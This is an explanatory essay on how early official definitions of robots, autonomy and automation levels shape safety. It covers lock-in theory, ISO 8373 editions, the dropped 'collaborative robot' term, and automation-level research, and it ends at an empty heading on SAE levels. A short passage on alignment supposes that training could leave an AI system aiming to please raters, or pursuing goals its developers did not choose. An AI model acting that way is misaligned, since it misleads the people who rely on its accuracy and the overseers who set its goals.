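# Do early official definitions help or hinder the safety of autonomous systems?

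## What is an official definition, and how does it get locked in?

An official definition is a meaning that a standards body, international organisation, regulator or legislature fixes for a term and expects or obliges others to use. Robots, self-driving cars, AI systems and the most capable AI models all have official definitions, and committees and legislatures wrote many of them while the technology was still changing. Their wording matters because a safety rule applies only to machines that fit its terms. For example, rules for automated driving systems cover a car that steers and brakes by itself on a motorway if its maker intends it to drive unsupervised, but not if its maker intends the driver to keep watching, even though the hardware may be identical.

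### Who writes them

Official definitions take three main forms. The first is the vocabulary standard, a list of terms and their meanings written by committees of engineers under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the engineering society SAE International. These standards are voluntary, and they exist so that a supplier and a customer in different countries mean the same thing by "robot".

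A statutory scope definition determines which things a law applies to, as distinct from what the law requires of them. Legislatures write these definitions, sometimes leaving an agency to fill in the detail. A scope definition can describe a technology poorly and still cover a sensible set of things.

When lawmakers or agencies set a numerical threshold, they replace a description with a measurement. The best-known example is the amount of computation used to train an AI model. They usually do this because they can't easily measure the property they care about, such as how dangerous a model is, but can easily measure a proxy for it.

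A voluntary vocabulary becomes binding when a law refers to it. SAE J3016, for example, is a vocabulary of driving automation written by a private committee. If a legislature writes "as defined in SAE J3016" into a permit law, the committee's wording determines who needs a permit. If the law names a particular edition, the old wording stays in force even after the committee improves it. If the law refers to the current edition, the committee can change what the law covers without a vote by the legislature. Contracts, insurance policies and purchasing rules can also bind people to the same definitions without legislation.

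Drafters also copy one another. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They traced most official definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" to a handful of sources, chiefly a 2009 edition of a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a 2019 document from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. This copying made definitions somewhat more consistent across countries, but it also spread the sources' ambiguities.

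### How a definition locks in

Definitional lock-in occurs when a definition persists after people know of better ones, because laws, contracts, data and habits depend on it. The idea comes from the economics of path dependence, the study of outcomes that depend on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David described how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout. Rival designs soon eliminated the jamming, but the industry still settled on QWERTY in the 1890s.

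David's explanation centers on touch typing, which instructors taught from the start on QWERTY machines. A typewriter was worth buying only if typists could use it (he calls this technical interrelatedness). Each extra QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each extra machine made the skill more useful to typists, so the cost of the whole system fell as it spread. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because they could rearrange keys cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn a layout.

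W. Brian Arthur modelled this kind of process formally in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), and Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Some adopters prefer technology A and some prefer B. Each gets 10 points for choosing their favourite or 8 for choosing the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its extra bonus exceeds the two-point preference for B, so people who prefer B also choose A. After that, A's lead can only grow. Which technology wins depends on which adopters happen to arrive first.

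In that version neither outcome is worse overall, but in Arthur's second version people settle on the option that is worse in the long run. Each person gets 10 points from A plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, or 4 points from B plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A, and so does everyone after. If they had all taken B, its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adoptions and reached 31 points after 90, compared with 19 for A after the same number. But nobody gains by taking B first. A regulator that drops a familiar vocabulary for a better one is like B's first adopter, because it has the disadvantage of being out of step while most of the benefit goes to those who follow.

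Applying the keyboard example to official definitions takes a further argument, and David supplied part of it. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likened the information channels and codes that organisations need to highly durable capital equipment. An official definition gets locked in roughly as follows.

1. Several manufacturers and regulators adopt a term, and anyone who arrives later with a different one has to translate every document they exchange.
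2. People then invest in the term. They write training courses, test procedures, contracts and further statutes around it, and most of that spending has no use under another definition.
3. Agencies collect data in its categories. If the boundary moves, the new figures no longer compare with the old, unless someone can recode old reports that may lack the necessary detail.
4. Some firms come to profit from where the line falls. A company just outside it saves the cost of compliance; a company inside it that has already paid may be glad of the obstacle to newcomers.

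Data collected under an official definition are already sorted by that definition. Because these data are also the evidence on whether the definition works, it is hard to use them to make the case for a better one.

### The critics of lock-in

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked both the example and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which retraining typists with Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Puffert, in his account of the dispute, describes those experiments as dubious. The ergonomic studies that the critics cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most.

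In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations that people conflate when they talk about lock-in. In the first, a choice persists but does no harm. In the second, it looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, it persists even though a better arrangement was known and feasible. They count only the third as a failure, because it is the only one in which people could have done better, and they think such errors seldom last in markets. In Arthur's second model, for example, the owner of B could sell below cost to early adopters and recover the money later.

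Pierson (2000), a political scientist, argues that this comfort barely extends to law, because no one can patent a better institution or raise venture capital against its long-run benefits, politicians work to short horizons, and the designers of political institutions usually build in a bias towards the status quo. Even the critics Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, are less confident that law escapes lock-in where it evolves out of earlier law. They do offer a counterexample, Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of how American states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. It found that the statutes drifted strongly towards uniformity, but that the earliest form of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

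Early wording does not always prevail, so lock-in has to be shown case by case. The attack on QWERTY weakens David's best example but does not refute his mechanism. The market remedy is largely missing for definitions, because nobody can offer a statutory definition at a loss and raise the price later. The critics' strongest remaining point is their question of whether anybody could have done better with what was known at the time. David did not accept even that, and in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) he called the critics' classification of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy.

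### Too early and too late

If definitions harden, there is a case for waiting to write them, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in a 1980 book why waiting also has drawbacks. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, restate his argument that early in a technology's life people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harms to say where, and that by the time the harms are plain, steering has become slow and expensive. For definitions, this means that drafters can change their wording most easily when they are still guessing. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later correct and keeping several options open. Some laws include a review clause for that reason.

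The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* survey of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, found that control has worked well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. The hard cases include newly identified causes of harm and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Self-driving cars belong partly to the easy group, because engineers have long understood how collisions injure people. General-purpose AI looks much more like the hard cases, so defining it early involves more guesswork.

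### The unsettled edge

Even a well-timed definition leaves some cases open. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether roller skates, bicycles or a toy car count. Hart called the plain cases the core of a term's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. This feature of general terms is usually called open texture, a name the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945 (Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*). Careful drafting reduces the number of doubtful cases but can't eliminate them, because inventors keep producing new ones.

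One can try to settle the question with a checklist. In Hart's example, a vehicle is normally used on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. Anyone who treats these conditions as always necessary and sufficient must ban an electric toy car from the park and allow a bicycle or an aeroplane. Banning the toy car is over-inclusion, where a rule covers something that its purpose gives no reason to cover. Allowing the aeroplane is under-inclusion, where a rule misses something that its purpose gives every reason to cover. Because both faults depend on the rule's purpose, a definition that suits one law can be bad in another.

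In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart said that freezing a term in this way settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. Someone who bans vehicles for the sake of quiet has never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric car, so they have no intention about that case for a better word to capture. Hart's remedies include general standards such as "reasonable care", and broad aims that a specialist agency turns into rules once it knows the cases.

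The same chapter contains the best argument for fixing some things early. The law can prescribe either side of the road, as long as everyone can tell which side it is. When a definition only serves to coordinate people in this way, an arbitrary choice is fine and delay only does harm.

Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought this picture gave too much weight to words. According to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, Fuller held that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. If so, bad definitions do less damage in court than one might fear, because sensible judges will read them in light of their purpose. But compliance officers and test engineers, who apply technical definitions daily, have less freedom to do this.

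### Automation, autonomy and alignment

Some of the trouble with definitions in this field comes from the word "autonomy". "Automation" is straightforward and means that a machine performs a task a person would otherwise do, but "autonomy" has two senses. In most official texts it means operating without human intervention, and in other uses it means setting or pursuing one's own goals. A driverless metro train has a lot of autonomy in the official sense but no goals of its own. An AI system that must wait for a person's approval before every action has almost no autonomy in the official sense, but training may have left it with a tendency towards some end that its developers did not choose.

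That possibility is the subject of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend rather than some other goal it acquired in training. The problem exists because developers shape a modern system's goals indirectly, by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well on training tasks, and more than one goal can produce good scores. For example, training on the approval of human raters might produce a system that aims to be accurate or one that aims to please the raters, and the two would behave alike until the raters were wrong about something.

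Safety work therefore divides into two kinds. People who prevent accidents study failures, operating conditions and who takes over when the machine cannot cope. Alignment researchers study propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when free to choose, as distinct from what it is able to do. A definition that sorts machines by how closely a person supervises them helps a crash investigator determine who should have been watching. But it also puts an aligned system and a misaligned one in the same category whenever both run unsupervised. That is acceptable for cars but becomes a problem if lawmakers apply the same definition to systems whose goals are in doubt.

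### What counts as evidence

A definition affects safety by changing what people do, so the useful evidence is a change in behavior that can be traced to the wording. For example, a firm might file crash reports it would otherwise have kept private, or a developer might redesign a product, or merely redescribe it, to fit a more convenient category. The fact that an accident involved a product in some category shows very little about the definition's effect.

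Comparing countries that define the same thing differently helps show a definition's effects, though other laws usually differ too. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of facial data. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this result mainly to differences in privacy law rather than to the distinction between model and system.

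Harm caused by a definition should also be distinguished from harm caused by its misuse. A company whose advertising contradicts the standard it cites is misusing the definition, and the fault is the company's. The definition itself is at fault when a company follows the text exactly and a dangerous product still falls outside the rule. Some definitions are so easy to misread that their drafters should have foreseen the misuse, in which case the drafters and the company share the blame.

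Without an official definition, a term would usually still have had some meaning. Companies would have used their own marketing terms, courts would have relied on ordinary speech, and neighbouring jurisdictions would have written incompatible laws. A fair test compares the actual definition with that likely alternative and with any better wording available at the time. The second comparison is the critics' test of remediability, and Pierson is right that it has limits. It suits a judgement about policy, which depends on whether the harm could have been avoided, but even an unavoidable mistake has consequences that need explaining.

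Effects on research are the hardest to establish, because there is no record of the studies that nobody ran. The best available evidence is whether researchers used the official categories to decide what to measure. If they ignored those categories and made up their own terms, the official definition can't have helped or hindered them much.

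## What did the official definition of a robot settle, and what did it leave out?

Around 1980, the robot industry's trade associations in Japan and the United States disagreed about what a robot was. The Japan Industrial Robot Association recognised six classes. The simplest were manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence machines, which repeat a series of movements that users cannot easily change. The most advanced were "intelligent" robots that respond to what they sense. The Robot Institute of America required a robot to be reprogrammable, so its definition excluded the two simplest classes.

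This greatly affected the totals, because most of Japan's machines were fixed-sequence. Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities estimated that Japan had 76,500 working robots at the end of 1980 by its own definition and 11,250 by the American one, in a background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), written for the US Congress. The United States had 4,370. Japan's lead was therefore more than seventeen to one or less than three to one, depending on which definition was applied to its machines.

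Converting the Japanese count to the American definition took guesswork. The Japanese association had not previously separated fixed-sequence machines from reprogrammable "variable-sequence" ones, and its combined category held 45,760 machines at the end of 1979. Aron assumed that 4,300 of them were reprogrammable, though he also had a higher estimate of 10,250. Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, also used the American definition but put Japan's 1980 stock at 14,246, about a quarter above Aron's total.

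Robots were also hard to count in trade figures. US customs had no separate category for industrial robots until 1981, which Hogge and Cutchin attribute partly to low imports and partly to the lack of an internationally agreed definition. The customs nomenclature that many other countries shared still had no such category in 1983, so officials classified robots as spraying, lifting or welding equipment, depending on their job.

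Using a common definition changed how Japan and Sweden compared. In *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, Tani (1987) applied an early ISO proposal that resembled the American wording and removed manual and fixed-sequence machines from the Japanese data. He then divided each country's robots by its manufacturing workforce. In 1980 Sweden came out slightly ahead of Japan, with about 1.3 robots per thousand workers. If he had used Aron's count of 76,500 machines, Japan would have had nearly seven per thousand, far ahead of Sweden. Tani also used the comparable figures to estimate how far other countries trailed Japan, from 4.3 years for the United States to 7.5 for the United Kingdom.

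Participants in the 1981 workshop had already seen the risk of setting standards too early. The Office of Technology Assessment listed among its open questions whether technical standards would help the industry spread or "prematurely freeze the state of the art".

### ISO 8373 through its editions

ISO largely adopted the American position in the dispute. *Manipulating industrial robots* (1994), the first edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 8373, classed fixed-sequence machines as manipulators, not robots. Two later editions, *Robots and robotic devices* (2012) and *Robotics* (2021), changed the definition substantially.

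| Edition | "Robot" | "Autonomy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", for industrial automation | No entry among the general terms |
| 2012 | "actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes with a degree of autonomy", moving within its environment to perform intended tasks | "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention" |
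| 2021 | "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning" | Same as 2012 |

An axis here is a direction in which the machine can move, usually a joint. The 1994 wording described factory arms well, but the industry was already interested in other kinds of robot. In June of that year, the Japan Robot Association dropped "Industrial" from its name to include "personal robots", according to its *About JARA*. ISO published its factory-only definition in December and kept it until 2012, a decade after iRobot began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner. This long delay probably did little harm, because ordinary product-safety law applied to household appliances whether or not ISO called them robots.

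The draft fourth edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) adds a note under "robot" on classifying robots by their intended use, but keeps the 2021 definitions of "robot" and "autonomy" word for word.

### Four machines and the 2021 wording

An arm that welds car bodies has a program and motors, and it manipulates a tool, but its autonomy is less obvious. Many such arms replay a path a person taught them and sense little beyond their own joint positions. ISO avoids the problem by defining "industrial robot" separately, as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, without mentioning autonomy. Service and medical robots have to meet the general definition first.

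A robot vacuum cleaner easily qualifies as a robot. It moves around a room and reacts to obstacles without anyone steering it, and ISO lists cleaning among the tasks of service robots. The 1994 wording would have excluded it both because it is not a manipulator and because it does not work in a factory.

The definition also covers a self-driving car, and ISO lists transporting people as a service robot's task. But a car that only keeps its lane while the driver watches arguably fits too, because the definition requires only "a degree" of autonomy. ISO suggests judging that degree by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people, but sets no minimum. Even an automatic sliding door may qualify, since it has a controller and a motor, senses people approaching and positions a panel, although the two-axis requirement of 2012 would have excluded it.

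A software agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, is not a robot under the ISO definition because it has no mechanism, even if it manages a company's purchasing or breaks into a bank's computers. If someone connects the same program to a mechanical arm, it becomes part of a robot, because ISO counts the control system as part of the robot. This definition suits engineers whose main concern is moving machinery that can crush or cut people, but it makes "robot" a poor basis for rules about AI in general. The later official definitions of an AI system do not require a body.

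ISO defines autonomy only as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention, which assumes that somebody has already chosen the goal. If a machine skilfully pursued a different goal, an engineer using this vocabulary could describe that only as a failure to perform the task.

### What the vocabulary made possible

The vague definition of "robot" has mattered little for safety, because the safety standards depend on narrower terms. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its first part excludes military, medical and consumer robots, along with service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482, first issued in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and wearable machines that assist walking. The split is useful because a factory standard can be written for trained adults and a controlled floor, while a household standard has to allow for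 children and visitors.

The vocabulary deserves only part of the credit for this. ISO issued a version of ISO 10218 in 1992, two years before the first edition of ISO 8373, although a 1988 technical report had already set out some of the terms. People also continued to count robots differently despite the shared definition. Electronics360's *What Makes a Robot a Robot?* (2013) reported that the market analyst Kiran Patel used ISO's three-axis test for his own figures but found that the term was used more loosely in China, where a "robot" might be "just a servo motor with an actuator".

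ISO classifies robots by use, so similar machines can fall into different categories. In an example from the 2012 edition, a jointed arm on a production line is an industrial robot, but a similar arm that serves food is a service robot. The two arms may have nearly identical hardware, but their hazards differ because they do different work around different people. The same reasoning eventually undermined the term "collaborative robot".

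### The trouble with "collaborative robot"

The first "cobots" were lighter and more flexible than ordinary industrial robots and relied on their human coworkers for power, which was meant to reduce injuries, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. Manufacturers later used the name for powered arms that could work beside people, often with limits on force and speed. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (2010), a draft of the 2012 vocabulary, also defined "collaborative robot".

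Suppose a manufacturer sells an arm that stops when it bumps into someone. With a soft gripper, the bump may leave a bruise, but if the buyer fits a blade, it can cut deeply before the arm stops. A heavy metal part adds momentum, and the arm can trap a hand against a nearby wall. The manufacturer controls none of these things, which is why ISO 10218-1 treats a robot as an "incomplete machine". Labels on such arms nevertheless encouraged buyers to assume they could put them next to workers without a fence and without assessing the finished installation.

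The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It dropped the term "collaborative robot". Packaging News' *What's in a name?* quotes the standard's drafters as writing that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". An application includes the tool, the task and the workspace as well as the robot. It is collaborative if it contains at least one collaborative task, according to the definition reproduced by the equipment maker IDEC.

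A robot sold for collaboration may be dangerous in a particular job, while any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment, as ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* cites safety scanners and light curtains, which detect people near the machine. The robot's own properties still matter. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists changes that include two classes of robot with different functional-safety requirements and a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. The drafters therefore replaced the reassuring term "collaborative robot" with a measurement, and left whoever assesses the whole installation to judge whether it is safe.

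Buyers who skipped the risk assessment were misusing the standard, since the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 already had a separate part on integrating robots into complete systems. But the misuse was easy to foresee, because the term "collaborative robot" attached a property of the workplace to a product. The case against the definition rests on this engineering argument, not on a count of injuries. Manufacturers would have advertised cobots even without an official definition, so the term would have survived. However, the drafters knew enough in 2011 to define only collaborative applications, so the error was avoidable even by the strict test that critics of lock-in apply.

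In its 2021 vocabulary, ISO defined collaboration as operation by "purposely designed robots" and a person in the same space. The December 2025 draft repeats that phrase, ten months after the safety standard abandoned the idea that collaboration depends on a specially designed robot. American standard-setters have moved faster, and their version of ISO 10218 discourages the word "cobot". Manufacturing Dive expects the change to affect how companies design, certify and market these machines, and quotes one robotics engineer who called it overdue.

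### The European Parliament's "smart autonomous robots"

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation that would have set common EU definitions of "smart autonomous robots" and related systems. It also wanted a register of advanced robots. According to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), members acted partly to get ahead of several countries that were planning their own standards, because they did not want the EU to have to follow rules set elsewhere.

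The blog post *Robot Charter* (2017) reproduces the four characteristics that the Parliament's legal affairs committee had suggested: the capacity to acquire autonomy through sensors or data exchange, the capacity to learn from experience, the form of the robot's physical support, and the capacity to adapt its behaviour to its environment. These describe a research ambition better than they define a legal category. The list gives no threshold for learning or adaptation, so a manufacturer could not have told from it whether a thermostat-controlled heater with a learning function and a motorised valve had to be registered.

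One objection, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, was that EU law already covered robots through its rules on machinery and general product safety, and that further rules on medical devices and civil aviation were on the way. Lawyers writing for JD Supra asked whether the legislator had taken inspiration from the nineteenth century or the twenty-first. The fiercest dispute was over another part of the resolution, which asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics rejected that idea in an open letter in April 2018, partly because they thought it overestimated what robots could do.

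The Parliament can ask for legislation but cannot formally propose it, and the Commission never put forward a definition of a smart robot. When it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it built the law around "AI systems" instead. It dealt with liability separately, proposing an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrawing it in 2025. It also proposed a revised product liability law that covers software, which was adopted in 2024. The delay probably helped, because a 2018 directive written around machines with a physical body would have covered delivery robots but missed the chatbots that reached the public four years later.

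## Did levels of automation help or mislead research on human supervision?

ISO requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" but gives no scale for measuring it. Researchers who study how people supervise machines had been using an unofficial scale since Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that later authors usually quote, the ten levels are roughly as follows.

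| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
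| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018) illustrated the middle levels with aircraft in a Japanese lecture whose title translates as *Automated Driving for What? Automated Driving for Whom?* An airliner's collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, and if one comes too close, a recorded voice tells the pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki puts this at level 4, because the system recommends one manoeuvre and the pilots decide whether to fly it. A more advanced version at level 5 would fly the manoeuvre itself once a pilot pressed an "OK" button. His level 6 example is a system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, starts a countdown and then begins a descent unless the crew stops it. At level 7, a system moves the rudder to stop the aircraft swinging sideways after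 an engine fails, and tells the pilots afterwards.

The levels leave out the rules for using a machine. International procedures require pilots to follow a collision advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so the advisory is close to an order even though it counts as a level 4 "recommendation".

### From one scale to four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They offered the model as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far.

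The collision-avoidance system is highly automated in the first two stages, since it picks up signals from the other aircraft and works out whether the two are on course to meet. It is moderately automated in selecting the manoeuvre, which the pilots then carry out by hand. The 1978 scale gives the whole system a single rating of 4. It would give the same rating to a much cruder system that recommended a manoeuvre only after the pilots had spotted the other aircraft and typed in its position.

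### A variable for experiments

Early experiments mostly compared people who had automated help with people who had none. A scale of levels let experimenters keep the task the same and vary how much of it the machine did.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students keep aircraft from passing too close to one another in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the others, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts. Students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose software normally resolved conflicts itself.

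In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 experiments that had varied automation in this way. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when the level is higher, the stage is later or more stages are automated. This method cannot rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late one, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the outcomes too, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

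| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Wickens and his colleagues named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no level below which automation helped without also worsening performance after a failure, which casts doubt on the popular advice to choose a medium level.

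Performance after a failure declined most with increasing automation in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, where the average tau was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation, so they advise keeping operators involved in decisions wherever recovery matters.

The evidence for the −0.90 is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. Griffiths and colleagues, a separate research group, tested two versions that fall on either side of the same boundary and also found slower recovery beyond it.

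### Do the results hold for experts?

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the four experiments that used other participants. Two tested military personnel on tasks that matched their expertise only partly or not at all. A third tested airline pilots, who did better with more automation while it worked. The fourth, with air traffic controllers, was the only one of the four to test recovery from a failure, and it found no effect on any measure. The meta-analysis therefore contained no evidence that professionals recover worse when a more automated system fails, though a single null result is only weak evidence that they don't.

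Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance in simple tasks. Their article was a reply to David Kaber, a co-author of four of the 18 experiments. By their account, Kaber also found the evidence inconsistent but wanted to keep the levels and make them finer, partly because they were convenient and partly because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. They object that a finer scale would need even more data on human performance, which the field has lacked since the 1950s, and they suspect that the concept itself is faulty. Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could make it more useful in design.

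Jamieson and Skraaning's later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. If the lumberjack effect applied, the crews should have lost situation awareness as automation increased. Their measured awareness rose instead, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

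In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the failure in the simulator was a valve that would not close, while the software guiding the crews kept working. More help from working software might well make a stuck valve easier to manage. They also criticised the awareness test, which asked crews which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more "out of the loop" as automation increased.

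The objection about the valve is the most damaging because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. Skraaning and Jamieson responded in 2024 by classifying automation failures and arguing that researchers had defined failure too narrowly. In some airline accidents, for example, a faulty sensor fed false readings to automation that otherwise worked as designed. Designers need to know about such cases, but the valve experiment did not test the original claim. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the effect's relevance to complex real work is still an open question.

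### Levels as a development plan

Meanwhile, the US military had been using levels to plan new equipment. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Pentagon stop using them.

It argued that a vehicle has no single level. A drone may follow a planned route by itself while one person operates its camera and another stands ready to land it by hand, and this division of work changes during the mission. Planners who treated the levels as milestones concentrated on adding automatic functions and gave too little attention to the displays and tools that would let operators see whether the vehicle was still doing what the mission required. Extra staff then had to fill the gaps, and the systems coped badly with unforeseen conditions.

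The Defense Science Board attributed much of this to a misreading of Sheridan. In its account, his levels described who was doing what at a given moment, but planners had treated them as stages of technical progress. However, a numbered list running from no automation to full automation makes that misreading easy. The board's view is an expert judgement informed by its review of many Pentagon-funded studies, not a measurement of how much the levels harmed any particular programme.

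The board proposed that designers examine three things instead of using levels: which people in the chain of command each function serves, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what is lost elsewhere when one area improves. The Pentagon could adopt this framework without changing any law. Bornstein (2015) presented it to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing from the department's autonomy research group.

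Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* in response to the board's report, and listed the usefulness of levels as the second myth. Their main addition was to split autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to cope alone, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers allowed, because a mistake would have been so serious. A scale that measures only how much a rover does alone would give the same score to a capable rover under tight control and a rover that could do no more. It would also fail to identify the dangerous combination of a lot of freedom and little competence.

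Some people who tried to use levels of automation at work gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had written a strict hierarchy of levels into their flight-deck policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't be ranked from less automation to more. After some experience with the policies, the airlines told pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent several meetings on levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

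### The difference official status makes

The airlines had to rewrite only their own policies. No permit or crash database depended on Sheridan and Verplank's levels, so people could drop or alter them without asking anyone. Inagaki, for instance, found a gap between levels 6 and 7 and added a level 6.5 for machines that announce an action while already taking it. One example is a Japanese train-control system that brakes automatically when a train is going too fast for the signal ahead. Sheridan himself helped write the four-stage revision.

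Experiments could also refute the scale, because its supporters used it to predict how people would perform. Official definitions seldom include such predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the SAE levels of driving automation as a simplified abstraction that stakeholders agreed on. An experiment may show that levels agreed on in this way are unhelpful for sorting cars, but only the SAE committee can change them.

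Even so, levels of automation have lasted nearly half a century without legal force. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines their effects on workload and trust. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels as part of a shared language for people who design human-machine teams. Levels probably persist partly out of habit and partly because researchers want to compare their results with those of earlier experiments.

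Researchers' continued use of the scale is probably not a failure under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because it is hard to name a better alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that they have no replacement ready. Without the scale, experimenters would probably have spent longer comparing automation with no automation, and would have had little chance of noticing that the trouble seems to start when the machine begins choosing actions. The military plans are harder to excuse, because Parasuraman and colleagues had shown twelve years before the board's report that one system can have several levels at once.

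## What do the SAE levels of driving automation say?

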